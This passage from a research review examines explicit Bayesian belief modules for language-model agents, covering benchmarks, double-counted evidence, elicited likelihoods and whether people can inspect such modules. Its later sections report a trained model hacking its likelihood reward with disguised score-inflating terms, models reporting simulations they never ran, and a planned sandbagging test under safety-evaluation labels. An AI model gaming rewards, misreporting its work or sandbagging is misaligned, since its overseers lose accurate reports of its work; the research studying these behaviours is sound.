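| Qwen3-8B, full history, trained on the benchmark | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| PABU (written notes), trained on the benchmark | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
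| LAMB, trained on the benchmark | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

LAMB beats GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, by a wide margin. Ding and colleagues conclude that longer context cannot make up for the lack of a structured belief, and say that their agent also outperforms frontier proprietary models. Their results contradict the second claim on ALFWorld, where Gemini-3-Flash does better. The proprietary models they tested were also not their makers' strongest. Because LAMB was trained on the tasks and the other models were not, the comparison does not separate the effect of the belief from the effect of training.

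The ALFWorld results roughly separate the effect of explicit beliefs from the effects of training and a short input. Training Qwen3-8B with the full history raised its success rate from 24.0 to 62.5 per cent. A version of LAMB whose acting model received only the current situation and the last action, with no belief, reached 80.0 per cent. Adding the shared vector without the competing hypotheses raised this to 86.0, and the full system reached 92.5. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from training and a short input, while the competing hypotheses added 6.5 points, or 13 of the 200 tasks. The separation is rough because the full-history agent may not have had the same training as LAMB.

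A learned memory can also lower the success rate. When Ding and colleagues replaced the structured belief with twelve ordinary vectors, success fell to 46.5 per cent, far below the rate with no belief. They did not test LAMB with equal weights on all eight hypotheses, so it is unclear whether the weights contribute anything beyond the hypotheses.

### What the probabilities add

The clearest test of whether probabilities themselves help is *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It leaves the language models unchanged and adds an exact belief module, written by hand for each game. The agent can query the module for an object's location and get back a list of possible places with their probabilities. When the agent searches a place and finds nothing, the module sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest, as Bayes' rule requires.

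The module improved every agent tested, and it helped more than a version that only stored what the agent had seen. But it also contained information that the agents lacked. In one task, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the module, it used up its actions searching shelves, drawers and other places, several of which can never hold an egg in this game. The module listed only the places where the game can put one. Putting the same list in the prompt might have helped as much.

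A second experiment removed this difference. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that some hiding places were much more likely than others, then compared the full module with one that listed the possible places in random order without probabilities. Both agents completed about the same share of tasks within the limit of 30 actions, but the agent with probabilities finished sooner because it could search the likeliest places first. For ten places and the same kind of distribution as in the experiment, the calculated average is 2.9 attempts when searching in order of probability, compared with 5.5 in random order. Probabilities should therefore matter more when time is short or each search uses a lot of resources.

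### Strong models with the whole record

Language models have become good at some of these tasks without explicit beliefs. GLM-5.3 completed 93.3 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks in Luo and colleagues' test when given the full history, and the three rival memory methods each raised this to 94.8 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash completed 97.5 per cent in Ding and colleagues' version. Kumar and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 scored near the maximum on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without their module, so the module could only make it slightly faster. Grand and colleagues saw the same pattern in Battleship.

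This case is easy to make on ALFWorld, though. It is a well-known benchmark from 2021, its tasks take at most 50 actions in these experiments, and strong models have almost no room left to improve. On harder tasks, the gains from explicit beliefs do not shrink as consistently. On software faults, PoS improved GLM-5.3's score by 17 points, a larger gain than for the two other models. Kumar and colleagues' module also substantially improved Sonnet 4.6's results on BabyAI, where an agent sees only the squares in front of it, although they ran this test only once.

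Length also makes a difference. On LOCA-Bench, Luo and colleagues increased the description of the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Agents given the full history generally succeeded less often as the text grew, while PoS stayed roughly level from 96,000 tokens onwards and ended 11 to 16 points ahead of the best competing method. In Crafter, which allows 2,000 steps, Gemini-3-Flash with the full history unlocked 51 per cent of the achievements, and LAMB unlocked 59 per cent. That comparison covers only ten games, and LAMB had been trained on Crafter.

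None of the experiments with Agent-BRACE, PoS or LAMB added an explicit belief to a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There is good evidence that maintaining an explicit belief can help small models and medium-strength open models. The evidence on whether the best models need one is much weaker, and none of the evidence here covers tasks that last for days.

### The missing comparison

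A decisive test would use one current flagship model on tasks of several hundred steps, in a simulated world where researchers can compute the exact posterior. Every agent would get the same facts about how the world works and the same total number of tokens. One agent would read the full history and use its spare tokens to check its conclusions. Each of the others would get a list of the remaining possibilities, either without probabilities, with verbal labels for how likely each one is, with the exact posterior, or with the posterior's numbers shuffled among the possibilities.

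If the bare list did as well as the exact posterior, the benefit would come from tracking what is still possible, which software could do without probabilities. An agent that relied on the probabilities should do worse when they are shuffled, so shuffling them would test whether the agent uses them. If the full-history agent matched all the others, a separate belief would be hard to justify on performance alone.

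## When the explicit model is wrong or too costly to compute

Explicit beliefs helped agents most in games, where researchers had given the module a correct list of possibilities. In other settings, the prior or the likelihoods may be wrong, and exact updating does not correct them. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own proposal. Agents' messages are long, context-dependent and sometimes strategically framed, so a Bayesian controller may only replace the difficulty of judging uncertainty with that of choosing likelihoods.

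### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the flight user picks one cheap flight and two tools report it, one from the booking record and one from the confirmation email. The probability that the user is price-minded should rise from 0.5 to 0.727, but it rises to 0.877 if the assistant counts the reports as two separate choices. Systems built from language models are prone to this error because two calls to the same model share its training, and often its prompt and search results, so their errors tend to be correlated.

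One remedy is tempering, which is what the reliability weights in Papamarkou and colleagues' controller do when they are below 1. With a single weight α for every observation, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* writes the update for a hypothesis H in log-odds:

log-odds of H after T observations = prior log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T)

where λₜ = ln [P(observation t | H) / P(observation t | not H)]

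An α of 0.5 brings the two reports back to 0.727, but it would undercount two genuine choices, as with the copied news articles. Ten copies of a report would need an α of 0.1. Tempering also slows learning, since at an α of 0.35 a system needs almost three times as many independent observations to reach the same belief.

A more exact remedy is to model the dependence by adding a latent variable for whatever the sources share, as Papamarkou and colleagues suggest. In the flight example, that variable is the choice itself. Suppose each tool reads the choice correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. One report of a cheap choice then gives a belief of 0.685, and two give 0.722. More reports cannot raise it above 0.727, because they all concern the same choice. Without the extra variable, two reports give 0.826 and ten give more than 0.999.

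This still requires knowing which reports concern the same event, which is hard with forty web pages. A cruder approach pools sources that might share an origin and counts each pool once, but this discards any independent information within a pool.

### Small biases over many steps

A likelihood ratio that is 10 per cent too high at every step, as in the earlier flight example, can produce a strong belief without any evidence. Fifty messages that contain no information about the user's preference would move the probability of "price-minded" from 0.5 to 0.99, although the first message would move it only to 0.524.

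The errors do so much damage because they are all in the same direction. If each ratio were equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the errors would mostly cancel, and after fifty messages the odds would typically be wrong by a factor of about two. Tempering only delays the effect of a consistent bias. With an α of 0.35, the belief still reaches 0.84 after fifty messages and 0.99 after 150.

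Recalibration addresses the bias directly by refitting the likelihoods to recorded outcomes as new ones arrive. If the fit gets worse, Papamarkou and colleagues recommend more cautious updates until the developers correct it.

Recalibration requires many known outcomes. Suppose the module assumes that a message appears in 55 per cent of conversations with price-minded users and 50 per cent of those with speed-minded users, when the true figure is 50 per cent for both. Developers would need roughly 800 conversations of each kind to distinguish a five-point gap from chance at two standard errors. A system that handles thousands of bookings soon has that many, but one that runs month-long research projects might never have them. A new version of a tool can also make old records misleading.

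Adjusting only the final probability takes less data. Huang and colleagues do this by learning from examples how much weight to give a language model's stated probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, however, reports no clear overall gain from such an adjustment with Gemini-3.1-Pro.

### When the right answer is not on the list

An assistant has two hypotheses about a user who is choosing flights: "price-minded" (picks the cheap flight 80 per cent of the time) and "speed-minded" (picks it 30 per cent of the time). The user actually cares about legroom, and the roomier flight is the cheap one half the time, so after fifty choices the user has picked 25 cheap flights and 25 fast ones. Neither hypothesis fits, but "speed-minded" fits less badly, and the assistant gives it a probability of 0.999. More evidence makes the assistant more certain of this wrong hypothesis,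 because the posterior only compares the listed hypotheses with one another.

This undermines the simplest safeguard, which is to abstain or call in a person when no hypothesis is probable enough. The assistant's probability of 0.999 would pass any reasonable threshold.

A predictive check can reveal the problem by comparing the data with what the favoured hypothesis predicts. A speed-minded user should pick about 15 cheap flights in fifty, and would pick 25 or more only about once in 400 times, so a count that high is a good reason to stop trusting the posterior. However, the check requires a record of the choices, and it is weak early on. After ten choices, the chance of five or more cheap flights is 15 per cent, so seeing five would be little reason for doubt. The check also detects misfit only in the quantity being compared. If legroom had led this user to pick cheap flights 30 per cent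 of the time, a count of cheap flights would look normal.

A designer can prepare for a missing hypothesis by including a catch-all. Suppose "something else" starts with a probability of 0.05 and predicts cheap and fast choices equally often. After the same fifty choices, its probability is 0.89. This doesn't identify what the user wants, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask. The designer must still choose a likelihood for "something else", and this one worked well because it happened to match the legroom user's behaviour.

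A system can also add hypotheses during the task. In Filbry and colleagues' version of 20 Questions, the language model removes some animals from the list and adds others after every answer. They describe this as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, since nobody can list every animal in advance. A new hypothesis must also account for earlier evidence, so the system has to keep the history that a compact belief state was supposed to replace.

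Hypotheses proposed late also have an unfair advantage. A language model that has seen fifty choices can write a hypothesis that predicts exactly that sequence and so has a likelihood of 1. A hypothesis that treats each choice as a coin toss gives the same sequence a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. Unless the invented hypothesis starts with a tiny prior, it will end up with the higher posterior probability. It is safer to judge a hypothesis only on evidence that arrives after it is proposed, although this slows learning.

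### How good are a language model's likelihoods?

When nobody has records to fit, designers often ask a language model for the numbers. An early system avoided asking for precise ones. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, had a language model list the factors behind a decision, such as how easily drivers could reach a proposed charging station. The model then rated 128 random combinations of factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". From these ratings, the system learned a probability pⱼ for each factor, so that the following formula came as close to the ratings as possible:

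P(outcome | all factors) = Π pⱼ / (Π pⱼ + Π (1 − pⱼ))

Here Π means the product over all factors. Three factors at 0.75 each give 0.964. The formula assumes that the list of factors is complete and that the factors are independent. If "on a busy road" and "near a motorway exit" are largely the same fact, the formula counts that fact twice.

The main test used 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same outcome. Each system gave the conditions separate probabilities, and Feng and colleagues checked whether these matched human judgements of which condition was stronger or whether the two were equally strong. BIRD scored 0.59 and GPT-4 scored 0.29, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to choose between them, so it could often tell which evidence was stronger even though it could not express the difference in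 separate probabilities.

Precise probabilities contributed little to BIRD's result. When the researchers replaced the learned values with 0.75 for any factor in favour, 0.5 for a neutral one and 0.25 for any factor against, the score with Llama 3.1 was still 0.57. BIRD answered "unknown" when a condition matched none of its factors, and its scores exclude those cases.

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave language models the diagrams of 80 Bayesian networks, had them fill in the probability tables, and compared the results with published numbers. A Bayesian network's diagram shows which variables depend on which, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables it depends on.

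Most of the models came closer to the published tables than a uniform guess did. Reading the probabilities from the models' next-token outputs gave worse results than random numbers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the main models when the true probabilities were near 0 or 1 and the least accurate when they were more even, a sign of overconfidence. All of these models are now old, and their training data may have included some of the networks, since the networks are public.

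Adding a few real observations greatly improved the language model's estimates. Nafar and colleagues treated each estimate as if it came from m imaginary observations, then added the real ones. Huang and colleagues use the same calculation to combine stated probabilities with repeated runs. Suppose a language model estimates that price-minded users pick the cheap flight 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If m is 10 and users chose the cheap flight in 24 of 30 recorded choices, the estimate becomes (10 × 0.6 + 24) / (10 + 30), or 0.75. In the 80 networks, the language model's estimates combined with three data samples did better than thirty samples alone.

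A language model's probability estimates can be poor without data. In one test on voting records from the US House of Representatives, probabilities from GPT-4o alone scored 0.24, below the 0.52 for random guessing. Adding ten real records raised the score to 0.85.

The most direct test of such likelihoods in a long task comes from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. An agent searches the web to forecast a yes-or-no event. For each search result, Gemini-3-Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, and in a separate call how typical it would be if the answer were no. The weight of the evidence is

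λ = ln [(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

Ratings of 8 and 4 give a likelihood ratio of 1.89, which would raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.654, or to 0.555 with an α of 0.35. Asking the model for the ratio directly worked worse because its answers were too extreme and often in the wrong direction.

The table compares this method with having the language model revise the forecast directly, using the same search results for 80 questions. On the Brier Index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 0.5 scores 50.

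| How the forecast changes | Best α | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at the starting value | – | 63.08 |
| Bayes' rule, each full search result rated alone | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| Bayes' rule, full results rated in light of an evidence summary | 0.35 | 64.93 |
| Bayes' rule, shortened results rated in light of the summary and earlier results | 0.35 | 65.73 |
| The language model revises it directly | – | 70.38 |

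When the model rated evidence without taking earlier evidence into account, the best α was almost zero, so Bayes' rule worked best when it barely changed the forecast. The ratings were more useful when the model was given the information the agent already had, presumably because it could then discount repetition. Even the best Bayesian version improved on the starting forecast by less than half as much as the model's direct revision did. The comparison also favoured Bayes' rule, because α was tuned on the same 80 questions.

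This is strong evidence against a module that takes every likelihood from a language model and has no outcomes with which to correct them. The experiment did not include likelihoods fitted to records, so it is not evidence against those.

### The cost of computing a posterior

A correct model can still be too large to use. A program that enumerates a million combinations per second takes about a thousandth of a second to get through the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, but 18 minutes for the roughly one billion combinations of thirty. Fifty updates over thirty variables would take 15 hours. If each combination needed its own call to a language model, even ten variables would require 1,024 calls. BIRD reduced the number of calls by rating only 128 combinations.

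Assumptions about structure can make the calculation much faster. If each of the thirty variables depends only on the one before it, an exact answer takes little more than a hundred multiplications. But assuming independence to save time may bring back the double counting of dependent evidence.

Sampling avoids enumerating every combination of values but may never try the right one. If all combinations are equally likely at first, 1,000 random guesses include the right one 62 per cent of the time with ten binary variables, and about once in a million with thirty. Evidence can guide the search if partly correct guesses fit it better than entirely wrong ones, but not if only the exact combination fits.

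A particle filter can also lose the right hypothesis through resampling, even when no evidence counts against it. Suppose 5 of 100 particles represent that hypothesis, and the next 50 observations favour no hypothesis. If the filter resamples at every step, it has about an 80% chance of losing all five. Resampling only when the weights have become very uneven avoids this loss.

Planning several questions ahead also takes more computation. With ten possible questions and two answers to each, looking five questions ahead means considering 3.2 million sequences. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest looking only one step ahead or training a network in advance to estimate what a question is worth. With such a network, the controller would depend on amortised inference, with no guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

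### Does in-context learning avoid these faults?

A language model that reads all the evidence itself can sometimes recognise a repeated fact without an explicit model of how the findings depend on each other. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports an experiment that added redundant findings to patients' records at 4,545 points. The estimated risk did not change in 96.99 per cent of cases, whereas a module that treated every finding as independent would have changed its estimate each time. The average change across all cases was 0.74 percentage points, which means that the few estimates that wrongly changed did so by about 25 points on average.

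A language model can also think of an explanation that nobody listed. One question in the forecasting study asked whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the model's forecast stayed at 0.65 for several steps. At the last step, with no new search result, the model combined earlier hints that the site used static map images, which take years to update, and lowered its forecast to 0.28. The name did not appear. A module that had scored each result once and deleted it could not have made this revision. But the other four runs did not make this inference, and the average forecast was 0.57.

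In-context learning also gives biased weights to evidence, and no one can read those weights off as numbers. In the clinical experiment, strong evidence moved the estimates further towards deterioration than towards improvement, even after adjustment for how far each estimate could move. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule, but that every model tested updated too little. Updating too little resembles tempering with an α that nobody chose. It limits double-counting when evidence is repeated, but makes too little use of independent evidence.

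A language model may also give its earlier beliefs the wrong weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a law in which the model raises its earlier probabilities to the power 1 + a each time it receives new evidence, where a varies by model and subject. Bayes' rule is the case where a = 0. If a were −0.1 at every step of a long task, evidence from twenty steps earlier would keep 12 per cent of its weight. Discounting old evidence this way would help if the user's preferences had changed, but would otherwise do harm.

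In-context learning does not remove the need for heavy computation either. On the harder version of Filbry and colleagues' protein task, models that could not run code set up the problem correctly and identified the need for simulation, but then either used approximations that were too rough or reported results from simulations they had never run. Giving Gemini-2.5-Pro the ability to run code fixed this failure.

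In-context learning therefore partly avoids the problems of dependent evidence and missing hypotheses, because the model still has the original text and can reinterpret it. Biased weights and poor approximations remain, but they are not stated explicitly. The better choice depends largely on whether outcomes are available. If developers have outcomes for thousands of past cases, they can find a module's faulty likelihood and replace it. Otherwise, the forecasting results suggest using the language model's direct judgment rather than a posterior built from its own ratings. Filbry and colleagues propose a compromise in which the language model makes the updates, using code where necessary, and the system keeps the resulting probabilities as an explicit belief state.

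## Can people inspect and trust a separate reasoning module?

A module that is no more accurate than a language model's direct judgment could still be worth having if people can see how it reached its answer. Someone who finds a bad assumption can then correct it before the system acts on it. This argument for safety has four premises:

1. The module stores its hypotheses and probabilities in a form that people can read.
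2. It updates them by a known rule, so anyone with the same evidence can redo the calculation.
3. People who read the assumptions can tell good ones from bad ones.
4. When someone corrects an assumption, the conclusion changes, and so does what the system does.

### What a reader can check

The known update rule is the safest of these premises. Anyone can recompute 0.670 from the flight assistant's prior, its likelihoods and three choices, or rerun a particle filter with more particles. A language model's written reasoning doesn't give the same assurance, because the model may have reached its answer first and then written the reasoning to fit.

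Knowing the rule also lets people see which assumptions matter. After cheap, cheap, fast, the evidence favours "price-minded" by about 2 to 1, so the user is more likely than not to be price-minded if the prior for that hypothesis is above about 0.33. Choosing a prior of 0.4 or 0.6 therefore makes no difference if the decision depends only on which hypothesis is more probable.

Readable hypotheses are less help than they seem, because their names can imply more than the program defines. In the flight program, `price_minded` means only that the user picks the cheap flight 80 per cent of the time. A traveller who likes early departures will get a high probability for `price_minded` if the early flights are usually cheap. A reader might infer from the name that this traveller would accept a long layover to save money, but nothing in the program supports that. Large belief states are also hard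 to read. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion possible combinations, each with its own probability, so people see a summary, which may hide how the variables depend on one another.

Whether a correction changes the system's behaviour depends on the design. In Papamarkou and colleagues' proposal, the controller computes the next step from the belief, so correcting the belief can change the step. If the language model instead reads the module's number and chooses the step itself, its choice may not reflect the correction.

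### Who chooses the assumptions?

The most serious objection is to the premise that people can recognise bad assumptions. In many of these systems, a language model picks the variables, sets the priors and interprets the evidence. Those choices may determine the conclusion before the module runs, in which case the exact arithmetic only makes the conclusion look more rigorous.

Suppose a coding agent investigating a system failure lists three possible causes but leaves out the real one, its own last edit. A reviewer reading the list will notice the omission only if they think of the edit themselves.

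Slightly biased readings of the evidence can also determine the conclusion, as with the fifty uninformative messages that raised a belief from 0.5 to 0.99. Few reviewers would object to any one of those readings.

Supporters can reply that the module at least divides the problem into parts that people can check separately:

| Part | Usual source | How a person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| List of hypotheses | Language model or designer | Compare it with a list that someone else wrote without seeing it |
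| Prior | Language model or past records | Compare it with how often each hypothesis was true in the past |
| Record of events | Language model | Compare a sample with the original text |
| Likelihoods | Language model or past records | Compare them with known outcomes |
| Update | Stated rule | Redo the calculation |

This reply works well for a short list of hypotheses in a field with good records, such as flight bookings. It is weaker for a new kind of problem, where nobody has outcomes to compare with the likelihoods. Most of the evidence that people can find such faults also comes from specialists. Wong and colleagues found the canoe and injury errors by reading programs that their own system had written. This does not show that a hospital manager or a regulator would have found them.

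### Programs that cheat on their score

The objection is more serious if training can reward the language model for writing misleading programs. Domke's method weights each program based on its marginal likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data. A developer might also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write programs with high marginal likelihoods. The model could then learn to raise the reported likelihood without writing programs that explain the data any better. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, call this likelihood hacking.

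A marginal likelihood is a fair score only if the probabilities a program gives to all possible datasets sum to 1. A program that gives more probability to one dataset must then give less to others, so it can score well only by predicting well. Before the first choice, the flight program gives "cheap" a probability of 0.55 and "fast" 0.45, which sum to 1.

Counting the choice twice produces invalid probabilities. A cheap choice now contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a price-minded user and 0.09 for a speed-minded user. With equal priors, "cheap" gets 0.365 and "fast" gets 0.265. These add up to 0.63, but they should add up to 1 because the user has to choose one of the two.

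Double counting lowers the score here, because squaring a probability makes it smaller. With continuous measurements, it can raise the score, because a probability density can be greater than 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of almost 4 at its centre. Counting a measurement at the centre twice squares this to almost 16, and the total over all possible measurements becomes 2.82 instead of 1.

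To see whether a language model would find such tricks, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. Each program had to model a dataset of three values, each zero or one. Only eight such datasets exist, so the researchers could add up the probabilities a program assigned to all of them, with small errors from estimating each one. The reward was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. A program without such tricks cannot score above 0, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

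In each of the two training runs, one of the eight programs that the researchers checked had a violation by step 5. Some programs earned rewards between 7 and the researchers' cap of 20. Every program with a reward above 3 used a command that adds an arbitrary amount to the score. One added a constant of about 9.21, which multiplies the probability of every dataset by 10,000. Others gave the extra term an innocent name, such as "regularisation", an ordinary technique for keeping a model from fitting noise.

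Programs that scored above 0 were rare: 64 of the 17,522 valid programs in the first run and 42 of the 17,042 in the second. The model's instructions also listed the score-adding command as permitted, which made the trick easier to find. But training seemed to matter, because the command appeared in 4.6 and 3.6 per cent of the valid programs in the two runs, while a rough check of 1,400 programs from seven untrained models found exploits of any kind in only 0.79 per cent. In a harder task with a 7-billion-parameter model, one cheating program scored 1,841.57 when the average was −2.86, though training did not make the model write such programs reliably.

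A constant bonus multiplies every possibility equally, so it leaves a program's own posterior unchanged, and someone who looked only at the program's answers would see nothing wrong. But the bonus distorts comparisons between programs. In the simplified version of Domke's rain problem, the program that treats days as independent gets about 3 per cent of the weight. With a bonus of 9.21, it would get 99.7 per cent. Domke does not train the language model on this score, so his system doesn't encourage this kind of cheating, but a developer who automated the search for better programs might encourage it.

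### Three rules that keep the score honest

Karwowski and colleagues designed a small probabilistic programming language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three restrictions:

- A program must observe each data point exactly once and cannot use its value before then.
- No command can add an arbitrary amount to the score.
- Observations can use only proper distributions, whose probabilities sum to 1.

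They prove that for every program in this language, the probabilities of all possible datasets sum to 1. The proof starts with a single data point, where the sum is 1 because the distribution is proper. With two data points, the program may use the first to predict the second, so it gives the pair a probability of P(first) × P(second | first). For any value of the first, the probabilities of the second sum to 1, so the total for all pairs is the same as for the first alone. The same argument applies to each further data point. If the program chooses between two branches at random, its total is a weighted average of the branches' totals, which are both 1, so it is also 1.

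The researchers also wrote two checkers for existing languages. One of them, SafePyMC, inspects a PyMC program before inference starts. It rejected all 20 high-scoring exploits they selected and accepted the one legitimate program they tried. This was an easy test, because banning the score-adding command alone would have rejected all 20. In a larger check of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had scored above 0. It cannot offer a complete guarantee, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs.

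SafeStan, a checker for the language Stan, can guarantee more because Stan's syntax is stricter. Karwowski and colleagues tested how much ordinary modelling its restrictions would rule out by having a language model try to translate 1,163 existing Stan models. The language model classed 721 (62 per cent) as needing no changes or only mechanical ones, and the researchers ran the original and translated versions to confirm that the results matched. The most common obstacle was a prior that does not sum to 1, which modellers often use when they don't want to favour any value. The researchers estimate that using priors that do sum to 1 and adding a built-in command for mixtures of distributions would raise the share to 79.5 per cent.

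The restrictions also forbid some legitimate techniques, such as adding a term to the score to represent an expert's knowledge. Karwowski and colleagues accept this limitation when a language model trained for high scores writes the programs, but consider the restrictions unnecessarily strict for modellers people already trust.

When every program follows the rules, the one with the highest expected score on new data makes the predictions closest to the true distribution. That makes comparisons fair, but the best program in a set may still be poor. For example, a program that treats every flight choice as a coin toss passes all the checks. Two programs that make identical predictions also pass, even if one calls a latent variable "price-minded" and the other calls the same variable "prefers mornings". They score equally, so users can't tell from the scores which name is right.

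A checker also assumes the data are correct. If the language model recorded a fast choice as cheap, a valid program will correctly compute a score from incorrect data. Even a valid program's score can be wrong if the inference engine approximates it badly or a number grows too large for the computer to store. The theorem therefore addresses cheating on the score, but not whether the language model chose sensible variables or read the evidence correctly.

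### Proofs about a model of the world

Karwowski and colleagues' checkers establish one property of a program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for establishing something much stronger, that an AI system's actions will stay within acceptable limits. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

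For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how food and insulin change blood sugar, with probabilities for how patients differ. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day stay below one in 10,000. The verifier would have to show that the pump's software meets this limit for every situation in the model. If the model omits exercise, which lowers blood sugar, a patient's risk may exceed the limit even though the proof is valid.

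Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that conditions will stay similar. A self-driving car might drive safely for a million miles before other drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. Such changes are especially likely when a system is used for a long time. A deceptive system might also behave well only when it recognises a test.

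But a world model must describe those changing conditions, which is a problem in itself. The framework requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. An insulin pump's model has to include exercise, illness and faulty sensors, while a model for a system that advises millions of people would have to include how they respond to the advice.

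### A narrower programme at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running a programme called Safeguarded AI on these ideas since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed direction. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. He is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published as programme director in May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18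 million set aside for machine learning into mathematical tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

Software is a good place to start because people wrote the rules that govern it. An earlier American programme put formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, into real systems such as a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by security testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A successful firewall would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

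Supporters believe AI can do most of the work by writing the models and searching for proofs, while a small, trusted program checks the results. Dalrymple also expects such a checker to be harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case rather than a sample. People would then have to read only the specifications and the assumptions about the world.

An explicit world model may still be too long for people to review reliably. Suppose an AI system writes a large model with 50 faults, and reviewers have an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 92 per cent. A shorter model would be easier to review but would leave out more of the world, and reviewers would have to think of the omissions themselves.

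Ammann acknowledges much of this. As proofs become automatic, she writes, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which are "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". The programme therefore funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs. For scientific models of subjects such as the climate or the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. She thereby concedes the sceptics' main point, that for some subjects nobody can prove the model right. Supporters make a convincing case for software and simple devices, but they have not yet shown that it extends to systems that act on people and institutions.

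### Experiments on an AI system as a probabilistic program

The AI system itself may be a more manageable subject for a world model, because researchers can run it as often as they like. Transluce, a research organisation, proposed this in July 2026 in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, which treats a language model as the world and expresses experiments on it as Python programs. A program can change the model's prompt, training data or internal activity, and then measure what the model does. The central hypothesis is that any well-defined question about overseeing a model can be framed as Bayesian inference over the outputs of such a program.

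The main example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A program tests for it as follows:

1. It starts from a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The model under study does every task twice, once with a label that marks it as a safety evaluation and once without.
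4. Another language model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

Running the program shows whether a given type of task produces a gap. An investigator usually wants to know which types of task are probable given a gap of more than 1.5 points, which is a posterior over task descriptions.

Transluce plans to train a network to produce this posterior by amortised inference. Each training record would list an experiment's result before the task description that led to it, so the network would learn to infer the description from the result as it learns to predict the next token. The records would come from running about 100,000 programs, many based on experiments in published papers, on roughly 10,000 inputs each. Because the results come from running the code, the records would be accurate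 even when a program misrepresents the paper it is based on.

People could check the network's answers without understanding its internals. If it reports that the model sandbags on a type of task, anyone with access to the model can run the program on tasks of that type and look for the gap. A failure to find sandbagging is much harder to check, because the network may have missed the tasks where it occurs.

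A gap can also appear by chance. Suppose a task's two ratings typically differ by about 3 points (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. A search over 1,000 task descriptions would then produce about 13 gaps above 1.5 even if the model never sandbagged. Repeating the experiment with new tasks would expose most of these false alarms.

The choice of variables matters here as much as in the flight example. The program measures a difference in rated skill, but a model might simply write shorter replies when it sees the label. The program would also miss a model that sandbags only when it sees subtler signs of a test than a label. An investigator who reads the code can notice these gaps between the question and the experiment, but reading it does not remove them.

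The prior is harder to inspect, because no one writes it down. It comes from how often each kind of input appears in the training data. Suppose coding tasks produce a gap 80 per cent of the time and poetry tasks 20 per cent. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the probability that a gap came from a coding task is 0.8. If they contain ten times as many poetry tasks, the probability falls to 0.286. Transluce recognises that an unnatural mix of inputs could lead to poor answers.

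The same approach could test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer. The program would give the model other plausible lines of reasoning that lead to a different answer. If the model still gives its original answer most of the time, the written reasoning probably had little effect on that answer.

All of this is still a plan, and Transluce has not yet carried out any of the training stages or settled how to generate realistic inputs. It supports its hypothesis with worked examples, which show that people can write these questions as programs but not that a network can answer them. The sample session in which the assistant searches for a rare behaviour is imaginary.

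### What a public funder is asking for

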